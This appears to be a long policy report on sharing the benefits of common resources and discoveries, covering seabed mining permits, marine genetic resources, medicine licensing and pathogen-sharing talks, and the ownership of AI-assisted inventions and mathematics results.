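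In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under that law and asked officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing scheme was feasible (Executive Order 14285, "Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources"). The Metals Company applied through its American subsidiary within days. NOAA's rule of 21 January 2026 lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of "streamlining the process for qualified applicants".

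The company's combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, up from about 25,000 in its first application. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that after NOAA found the larger application fully compliant with the law, the agency still had to certify it, publish a draft environmental study and take public comments.

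A second application, for exploration alone, covers another 122,000 square kilometres. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reported in May that NOAA had certified it. Certification let the application proceed to an environmental study, but despite the headline, NOAA had not yet granted a licence. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that another company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an earlier stage of review in June.

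On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from The Metals Company. They say NOAA withheld documents that the public had a right to see, including studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to grant it an exploration licence and a commercial permit (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

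The United States can argue that a treaty it never joined does not bind it. Its opponents reply that common heritage has become customary law, which binds every country. The Metals Company is in a more awkward position because two of its other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts with the Authority. The Authority is investigating whether contractors have broken their obligations, and both subsidiaries have sued the Authority. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), this is the first dispute of its kind before the international tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, and it will test the limits of the Authority's discretion.

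An American permit also could not guarantee a market abroad. Under the convention, members must not recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system, so a buyer or smelter in a member country might face a legal challenge. That risk will matter much less if the United States buys and processes enough of the metal itself.

### Genes from the high seas

The High Seas Biodiversity Agreement, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach to living things in international waters. It covers marine genetic resources (genetic material of actual or potential value from marine plants, animals and microbes) and digital records of their gene sequences. For example, an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe might be useful in a medicine or a detergent.

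Researchers do not need a contract or anyone's permission to collect such material. They report their plans to a public information system, normally six months in advance, and report again after the expedition. Their countries must ensure that samples and sequence data go into publicly accessible collections or databases, generally within three years of first being used. Training and shared technology are meant to help poorer countries use the samples and data.

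The agreement also requires developed members, at first, to pay into a fund an amount equal to half their contribution to the agreement's budget, on top of that contribution. A country that owes $1 million towards the budget would pay another $500,000 into the fund, regardless of what its companies earn from marine genes. Members can later adopt other ways to set payments, such as a percentage of product sales or a fee based on how much each country uses these resources.

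This is easier to start than seabed revenue sharing because the first payments do not depend on a commercial success. But the payments are only weakly linked to any particular discovery. No state may claim sovereignty over the genetic resources, but the agreement does not ban patents on inventions made from them or require patent applicants to disclose the source. Negotiators dropped a draft article on intellectual property. A company could therefore use a freely available genetic sequence to develop a useful enzyme, then patent it. Other people could still read the original sequence, but might need a licence to make the enzyme. Members have yet to agree on the rules that will determine whether the patent holder owes anything extra.

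### Finding a resource and making one

The Heritage Foundation's argument about risk and labour is stronger for an AI model than for a nodule, because developers build AI models, whereas deep-sea microbes and nodules existed before anyone spent money looking for them. Governments could also declare the seabed common heritage before anyone had a mine there. Declaring today's model weights common heritage would take away something that companies already own and have spent billions of dollars to produce.

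AI is more like the mining equipment than the nodules. Companies developed the equipment at their own expense, and even the 1982 convention left it in private ownership. The convention only required them to license the technology to certain users at a commercial price, and industrial countries still refused to accept this. Like the nodules, the public writing and research that AI developers draw on existed before companies invested, but training a model does not use it up the way mining uses up nodules.

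## Medicines and pathogens: sharing by licence and contract

Drug companies, like mining companies, guard their technology closely, but some let other manufacturers make cheap versions of their medicines for poorer countries. They agree to this because they choose the terms and keep the markets where they earn most of their money.

Governments have had more trouble agreeing on how to share the viruses and other pathogens that companies study to develop vaccines. Countries that supply samples want a firm promise of vaccines in return, while companies want the samples quickly and with few conditions.

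### The Medicines Patent Pool

The number of people receiving treatment for HIV rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017. *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the increase to affordable generics, which are versions of a drug that companies other than its inventor make and sell. Indian companies could copy the early HIV drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. They need permission to copy many newer ones, and in 2010 the international health agency Unitaid founded the Medicines Patent Pool to negotiate that permission.

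The Medicines Patent Pool's *Licensing for Public Health* describes how patent holders license their patents to the pool, while keeping ownership, and the pool then licenses several generic manufacturers. The manufacturers develop their own versions, get regulatory approval and sell the drug in a fixed list of developing countries. The licences are non-exclusive, so the manufacturers compete on price.

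Roche, a Swiss company, gave the pool a licence for the influenza drug baloxavir that lets manufacturers sell it in 129 low- and middle-income countries. They may sell it for any use that American or European regulators approve, now or in the future, and may combine it with other drugs (*MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence*, 2026). Health Action International's *The Medicines Patent Pool* (2010) describes the original plan for the pool, under which manufacturers would meet agreed quality standards and pay royalties to the patent holder. The quality requirement remains, but some licences are now royalty-free.

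A patent holder gives up little by joining a patent pool, since few patients in the poorest countries could have paid its full price. It keeps its monopoly in rich countries, may earn royalties, and makes governments less likely to override its patent. Manufacturers gain a large combined market and can put drugs from different owners into one pill, which makes HIV treatment easier to take.

The best evidence that the pool makes a difference comes from the economists Galasso and Schankerman. They compared HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis medicines in the pool with others for which the pool's negotiations had failed. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. If the share of countries with a generic licence rose from 5% to 45% for medicines in the pool and from 5% to 15% for the others, the pool's estimated effect would be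 30 percentage points instead of 40.

*TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on licensing, reports that adding a medicine to the pool made it more than five times as likely that at least one generic company had a licence for that medicine in a given country. The effect was smaller in countries where HIV is common, possibly because companies had already made separate deals there.

The comparison may overstate the pool's effect, because negotiations probably failed most often with the owners who were least willing to license anyone. Galasso and Schankerman later found a much smaller effect on actual sales than on licensing, since each licence covers many countries and manufacturers do not enter all of them.

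Juneja, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs*, estimated that the pool's HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the pool. They counted patients in countries that gained access to a generic through the pool and multiplied by the difference between the patent holder's price there and the generic price. The result depends heavily on how many of those countries would have got generics without the pool. Some of the authors worked for the pool.

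### Lenacapavir

Gilead Sciences, an American company, licensed its HIV drug lenacapavir directly to manufacturers rather than through the pool. Two injections a year prevent almost all infections. TRT World's *Indian generic pharma firms at centre of global push to end HIV* dates the licences to October 2024. Six generic manufacturers may sell the drug royalty-free in 120 low- and middle-income countries.

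The low price came from separate deals. In September 2025 Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a South African research institute agreed with the Indian manufacturer Dr. Reddy's on a price of $40 per person per year. The Gates Foundation made a similar deal with another Indian company, Hetero. On 2 November 2026 Dr. Reddy's and its partners announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had tentatively approved the company's version, which should speed approval in other countries.

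Nobody may sell the generic in the United States while Gilead's patent is in force. Gilead's own version has a list price there of $28,218 a year, about 700 times the generic's $40, according to Daily Sabah's *US FDA approves generic twice-yearly HIV prevention shot*. An official at the Clinton Health Access Initiative estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV drugs. Even at the generic's price, supplying them all would cost $800 million a year, so access still depends on donors and health budgets.

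In Instinct Magazine's *HIV Prevention Shouldn't Cost a Fortune*, the initiative's head said that the two approvals came 16 months apart, whereas patients might otherwise have waited a decade. He added that more than 125,000 people in Africa had already started on lenacapavir. Until then Gilead had been the only supplier and could not meet demand in poorer countries.

Gilead left Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru out of its licence, although volunteers in all four took part in its trials. These are middle-income countries where the company can hope to charge more. The volunteers' contribution is much easier to identify than that of the miners and teachers in the argument from the tree of knowledge, so the volunteers have a stronger claim to an affordable supply. But because the licence is voluntary, Gilead alone decides whether to meet that claim.

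### Compulsory licences

A country that Gilead left out could override the patent by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets somebody use a patent without the owner's consent. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1995 agreement on intellectual property, requires members to grant 20-year patents, although the poorest countries need not yet do so for medicines, but it also allows compulsory licences. The government must normally ask the owner for a licence on reasonable terms first. It can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use, but it must always pay the owner adequately. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, WTO members confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as an emergency.

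Brazil issued a compulsory licence in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz, after price talks with the American company Merck failed, and imported Indian generics for less than a third of the price. Thailand licensed several drugs at about the same time, and Abbott, one of the patent holders, responded by withdrawing its applications to sell new medicines there. A government has to weigh the savings from a licence against the risk of retaliation. It may also get a lower price by threatening to issue one.

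TRIPS originally required manufacturers with a compulsory licence to supply mainly their own country, which did not help countries without drug factories. In 2003 WTO members created a procedure for exports, but it requires special packaging and notifications from both the importing and exporting countries. The only known shipments under this procedure went from Canada to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

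During the Covid-19 pandemic, India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights for all products needed against the disease. After 20 months of talks, members agreed in June 2022 on a much narrower decision that covered only vaccines.

| | Ordinary compulsory licence | 2022 decision on Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any WTO member | Developing countries |
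| Asking the patent holder first | Required, except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use | Not required |
| Exports | A minority of production, unless both countries follow the special procedure | Any amount, to other eligible countries |
| Payment to the patent holder | Adequate for the case | Adequate, but can be lower for humanitarian or non-profit supply |
| Time limit | Depends on the purpose of the licence | Five years, to June 2027 |

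No country is known to have used the decision. By the time members adopted it, manufacturers were making more Covid-19 vaccine than health services could give. Members could not agree to extend it to tests and treatments, for which demand might have been greater. An earlier decision might have helped more, but few companies knew how to make the newest vaccines, even with a patent licence.

### Patents without the know-how

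A patent must describe an invention, but a factory needs much more information to make it reliably and in large quantities. A skilled chemist can often work out how to produce an ordinary pill. Vaccines are harder because a small change in materials or temperature may alter the product, and staff usually need training from people who have made it before. Much of this knowledge is a trade secret, and a compulsory licence for a patent does not oblige the owner to share it or train anyone.

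In October 2020 the American company Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing process. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization (WHO), had to develop their own version of the vaccine from public information. They made a laboratory batch by early 2022, more than a year after Moderna's vaccine went into use. AstraZeneca, by contrast, passed its know-how to the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses.

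Technology transfer was the last issue governments settled when they negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that some countries wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. Under the final text, governments are to promote transfers "as mutually agreed", which WHO (2025) defines as "willingly undertaken" and on terms both sides accept. They are also to adopt policies on access conditions for the research they fund, such as affordable prices or licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Such conditions could achieve more than a later compulsory licence, because a company that wants public money has a reason to agree to share its know-how.

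A compulsory licence for an AI developer's patents would likewise help a rival very little without the secret model weights or training methods.

### Influenza samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratory network. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it expected the vaccine to be too expensive for its people. Without samples, laboratories elsewhere could not easily tell whether the virus was changing.

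The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. National laboratories send the network samples of influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. A company that wants a sample must first sign a contract with the WHO, and a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these commitments:

- donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes
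- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for the WHO at an affordable price
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price
- license manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license such manufacturers, or the WHO, without royalties.

Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, which was about half its running costs when members set the amount. Much of the money goes to helping poorer countries prepare for a pandemic.

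The framework gives the WHO some leverage, since a company has to sign before it receives the virus. But laboratories also publish the virus's genetic sequence, and a company that can develop a vaccine from the sequence alone does not have to sign. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011 to test whether companies would keep their promises, or whether the governments that host their factories would let the doses leave the country.

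### Shares of production under the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences, and receive vaccines, treatments, tests and money in return. The agreement recognises each state's sovereign right over its biological resources, rather than treating pathogens as common heritage, like the seabed.

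In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 50 million vaccine doses a month would aim to supply 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. WHO (2025) specifies that the products would go to the people at greatest risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

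These promises bind only "participating" manufacturers, through contracts with the WHO. Members left the rules on who must sign, and when, to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, but missed their first deadline for finishing it, in May 2026.

### The dispute over binding contracts

In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts that would bind companies from the moment they receive pathogens. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing the full obligations on everyone from the first stages of research, whether or not the work led to a product. They feared this would burden small companies and encourage researchers to get samples elsewhere, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026).

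By July, two proposals were under consideration. The African countries' proposal would let each country keep control of its samples and raw data, and give users access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases, with different forms of access for different users. Both include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for tracing each sample and the sequences that came from it. They differ over when a user would start to owe something and whether anyone could download data without registering.

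Drug companies say the system could slow research and weaken the incentive to do it. In *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026), their international federation, IFPMA, warned that compulsory payments could be "a major disincentive to innovation" and opposed any limits on intellectual property. In July, IFPMA (2026) added that the main obstacles to access have been financing, regulation and delivery, not supply.

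The concern about speed is reasonable. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Weeks of contract negotiation would have delayed that design. But under both proposals, users could quickly accept standard terms electronically before downloading a sequence.

The federation's claim about supply is less convincing. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Financing and delivery became the main problems only later. The federation also told the WHO's members in May that the reserved shares of production came from commitments the industry had already made (IFPMA), so it mainly objects to compulsory payments and conditions on using data.

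Developing countries reply that without contracts they would give up their samples and data with no enforceable guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that they also want users to register, while some proposals from richer countries would allow anonymous access. The WHO could not hold a company to its promises if it did not know that the company had used the data. In September, Cullinan's (2026) *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* reported that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the next round had stressed the need for contracts.

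A similar scheme for the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes shows how little voluntary payments may raise. Governments launched the Cali Fund in 2025 to collect contributions from companies that profit from such data. Its founders hoped for about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Only 16% of sequences in the main public databases list a country of origin, so it would also be difficult to work out whom to pay.

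Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, therefore proposes to impose the obligations when a company asks to sell a pandemic product, whether or not anyone can prove which samples or data it used. Love, who works for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, points out that a company can often get the same pathogen from another country, so the supplier has little bargaining power. His proposal would also leave researchers free to share data. However, governments with large markets hold most of the power over sales, and they would have to use it to benefit other countries. A poor country that refused to authorise a vaccine would mainly harm its own patients.

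The WHO's members have extended the talks to May 2027 and instructed the negotiators to produce legally binding contracts as well as the annex. In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases could take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They announced "significant progress" on 13 November but did not finish, and planned three more rounds for early 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

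Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is ready, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

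## Discoveries made with AI: who owns them and who can use them

In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 for any laboratory to use. A company that discovers something with an AI system can also share it freely, or it can patent the discovery, keep it secret, or publish it but keep the system to itself. Google DeepMind has varied in how freely it shares AlphaFold, its series of AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins.

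### AlphaFold's changing terms

A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts these shapes. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it also opened a free database of predicted shapes, which grew from about 350,000 proteins to more than 200 million in a year. At first DeepMind allowed only non-commercial use of the model's weights, but it dropped that condition in January 2022. Since then anyone, including a drug company, has been able to run the model or use the database as long as they credit the source.

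Google DeepMind says that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold. It also cites an analysis in which the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated that scientists using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimentally determined protein structures. The free predictions seem to have led to more laboratory work, perhaps because a rough prediction makes the measurements easier to interpret. Some of the increase may have another cause, since laboratories that adopt a new tool early are often already the fastest growing.

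AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how a protein binds to other molecules, including possible drugs. That made it more valuable commercially, and Google DeepMind set much narrower terms for its use. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published the paper without the code, so nobody could check the results properly. Google DeepMind released the code that November, but it gives the model's weights only to academics who apply, for non-commercial use.

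Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as Google DeepMind, helped develop AlphaFold 3 and may use it commercially. In January 2024 it agreed to design drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis, which together paid $82.5 million up front and promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeds. Other companies had to wait only a short time for a substitute. By the end of 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released Boltz-1, a similar model that anyone may use for any purpose.

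Boltz-1 was possible partly because the training data was public. Scientists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on them too. The argument that developers owe something in return for shared knowledge is unusually strong here because the contributors are easy to identify. The open AlphaFold database gave them predictions they could use in their own research. AlphaFold 3 gives academics some benefit in return, but offers nothing to a scientist at a small drug company whose earlier work helped to train it.

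### Why an AI system cannot be an inventor

If AlphaFold or a similar system helps find a drug, somebody will usually want to patent the drug, and a patent application must name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether the inventor could be a machine. Starting in 2018, he filed applications in about a dozen jurisdictions for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both.

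Nearly all the patent offices and courts that considered Stephen Thaler's applications refused to accept an AI system as the inventor. Henderson's *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery* lists decisions against him in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Japan and at the European Patent Office. Only South Africa granted him a patent, and its patent office does not examine who the inventor was.

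The American appeal court decided the question in 2022 from the wording of the Patent Act. The Act calls an inventor an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and refers to inventors as "himself or herself". The judges did not consider whether patents for machines' inventions would encourage innovation. They also left open what happens when a person uses AI to help develop an invention, as Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) points out, and this is by far the more common situation.

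### How much a person must contribute

In February 2024, the US Patent Office issued guidance requiring a person working with AI to contribute significantly to an invention to qualify as its inventor. It took this test from cases about joint inventors. It withdrew the guidance in November 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary inventorship rules.

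Under the ordinary rules, inventorship depends on "conception". An inventor must have in mind "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without much further research. The old test of significant contribution still applies, but only to decide which of several people count as inventors.

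If an engineer designs a new device and asks an AI system to model its performance, lawyers would look at whether the engineer conceived the design. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) makes this point with a similar example. A chemist who asks for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and makes the first one the system lists, has a weaker claim to be the inventor, because she had only a goal and the system supplied the solution.

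No court has settled whether the chemist conceived the molecule by reading and understanding the AI's answer. The Patent Office accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools, which gives some support to the argument that she did. But if reading an answer were enough, the requirement of human conception would exclude almost nothing. Crowell & Moring advise businesses not to assume that operating an AI tool makes someone an inventor.

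The uncertainty may not show for years. The Patent Office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the chemist would probably get her patent. But if the drug sells well, a generic manufacturer may try to overturn the patent. Its lawyers could ask for her exchanges with the AI system and argue that she conceived nothing. Henderson describes how companies prepare for this by recording who made each decision and why. Such records are difficult to keep well, because a drug project may use several AI systems over many rounds of work by chemists, biologists and data scientists.

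Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Thaler argued in the UK Supreme Court that even if DABUS could not be an inventor, he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns the calf of his cow. The court rejected this in 2023 because the rule that gives the farmer the calf applies to physical things, and Parliament had not extended it to inventions. The judges added that the case might have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court let Thaler name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

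### If nobody qualifies

If no human conceived an invention, nobody can hold a valid American patent on it, including the AI company. Once the invention is public, anyone may copy it. This could benefit many people, but it also gives whoever finds the invention a reason to keep it secret. A company could use an unpatentable manufacturing process in secret for decades, as the Chamberlen family did with their obstetric forceps.

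A company cannot keep a pill's molecule secret, because a rival can buy the pill and analyse it, but drug companies have other protection. In the United States, regulators wait at least five years after approving a new chemical drug before they approve a generic that relies on the original company's trials. For a drug made from living cells, the wait is 12 years. The chemist might also improve the molecule herself, or devise a new way of making it, and patent that. The lack of an inventor therefore leaves a company with less control over a drug, but still some.

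### Contracts over drugs found with AI

An inventor does not always own the patent. An employer may own the patent on a drug its employee invented, and a contract can pass that patent to another company. Henderson reports that when a drug company pays an AI company to look for molecules, the contract usually gives the drug company ownership of any that are found. The drug company would not want to spend years testing a molecule that the AI company might later claim.

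The model and the data are harder to divide. *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, describes three kinds of deal.

| | Who runs the model | What the drug company receives | What the parties have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research service | The AI company | Results, such as candidate molecules | Whether the AI company may keep the drug company's data or train on it |
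| Model licence | The drug company | Use of the model and its outputs | Who keeps a version adapted to the drug company's data, and who is liable if the original training data was not lawfully obtained |
| Shared model | Each participant, on its own data | Use of a model that all of them help to train | Who owns the improvements |

In the research service, the most common of these arrangements, the drug company never handles the model itself. If it lets the AI company train on its data, it can hardly take the data back, because deleting the files does not remove what the model has learned from them. The AI company may then use the improved model for a competitor. The drug company can forbid training on its data, but access to that data is often part of what it offers in return for the service.

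Licensing a model also creates risks for the AI company. GSK has licensed cancer models from Noetik, and Pfizer has licensed software from Chai Discovery. A customer with direct access to a model might extract its training data or work out how it was built, and trade secret law allows reverse engineering unless the contract forbids it. The customer might also use the model's outputs to train a rival model. If a molecule could infringe rights that the AI company already holds, the customer will want a promise that it can use the molecule anyway. Goodwin lists the scope of that promise among the most disputed points.

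Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives small biotechnology companies free use of models trained on Lilly's own research data, which Lilly values at more than $1 billion. In return, each company trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so Lilly does not see the raw data. This method is called federated learning. Goodwin found no established answer to who owns the improved model, so a company that helped make it valuable could have no claim on it beyond what its contract provides.

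Federated learning can also work between large rivals. Ten drug companies took part in MELLODDY, an EU-backed project that ended in 2022. They trained a common model on 2.6 billion confidential measurements of more than 21 million molecules. According to Henderson, all ten improved their own predictions and none saw another's data. The model served only the members, though patients might benefit from better drugs.

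### A share of the customer's discovery

OpenAI has considered taking part of the income from what its customers find. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, predicted that as AI moves into scientific research, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of anything a scientist or entrepreneur discovered with ChatGPT.

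Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, denied that the company would claim ownership of users' discoveries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said that large organisations had shown interest in such partnerships but that OpenAI had none. He said any future partnership would be a specially negotiated agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. OpenAI's ordinary terms give users whatever rights OpenAI has in the answers.

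On 3 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in one possible partnership OpenAI might pay a drug company's costs of using its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He too said no such arrangement existed.

A royalty of this kind would give OpenAI a right, agreed in advance, to some of the income, without making it an inventor or an owner. This could suit a small company that has a good idea and little money, but OpenAI would take a considerable risk. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, and the whole process takes 10 to 15 years, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. If OpenAI waived a $5 million fee on each of ten drugs entering trials, and one succeeded, it would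 need $50 million in royalties from that drug just to recover the fees, before allowing for the wait.

The fear that prompted Weil's denial was reasonable, because a laboratory that depends on one supplier's model has little power to refuse new terms. Competition protects customers better than a statement on social media does, and several strong models are currently available.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

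OpenAI also makes discoveries with its own models. On 28 August 2026 it began training a new one, which produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September that the model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems and mathematicians would advise the company on how to release the results. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, but it did not release the model.

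International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released the manuscripts under an open-source licence, so anyone can read and reuse them. OpenAI may not have had much to license, though. Nobody can patent a theorem, because patent law excludes abstract ideas, and American courts have refused copyright to works without a human author. OpenAI's main choice was therefore whether to publish the proofs or keep them secret.

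It is too early to know how many of the proofs are right. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

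One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The model's 199-page proof rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean version with a short statement that is easy to compare with the original claim, and an outsider has repeated the computer check.

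Mathematicians outside OpenAI can use a result like this at once, and other papers in the release already rely on it. But outside mathematicians cannot ask the model their own questions. OpenAI chose about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result needed the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that much thinking at $100 to $1,000. Many university departments could afford that if OpenAI sold them access. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly.

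Keeping the model private also makes OpenAI's account of its work hard to check. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that claims about solving problems with a single agent should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). His objection concerns how OpenAI got the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are correct.

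Other mathematicians complain about credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from OpenAI's earlier Astra model used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, an academic suggested that the new model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, then signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the subject's purpose.

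Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, because a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, mathematics could become less open even if the proofs are published. OpenAI has promised to improve its citations and to pay for workshops on the major results, but neither would help a young mathematician who tells colleagues about a good idea and then sees a company finish it in an afternoon.

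### The enzyme dispute

In biology, the question of unpublished work led to a more specific accusation. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that Claude agents had searched large DNA databases and found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). The system has repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic does not yet know what the new system does.

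Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. It acknowledged that other scientists had already identified the system's central enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. But it claimed that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the rest of the system, including the repeated sequences and an additional protein (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

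Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier, using the same 2022 experimental data that Claude had analysed. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives these details from a New York Times investigation, which The Irish Times also published as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

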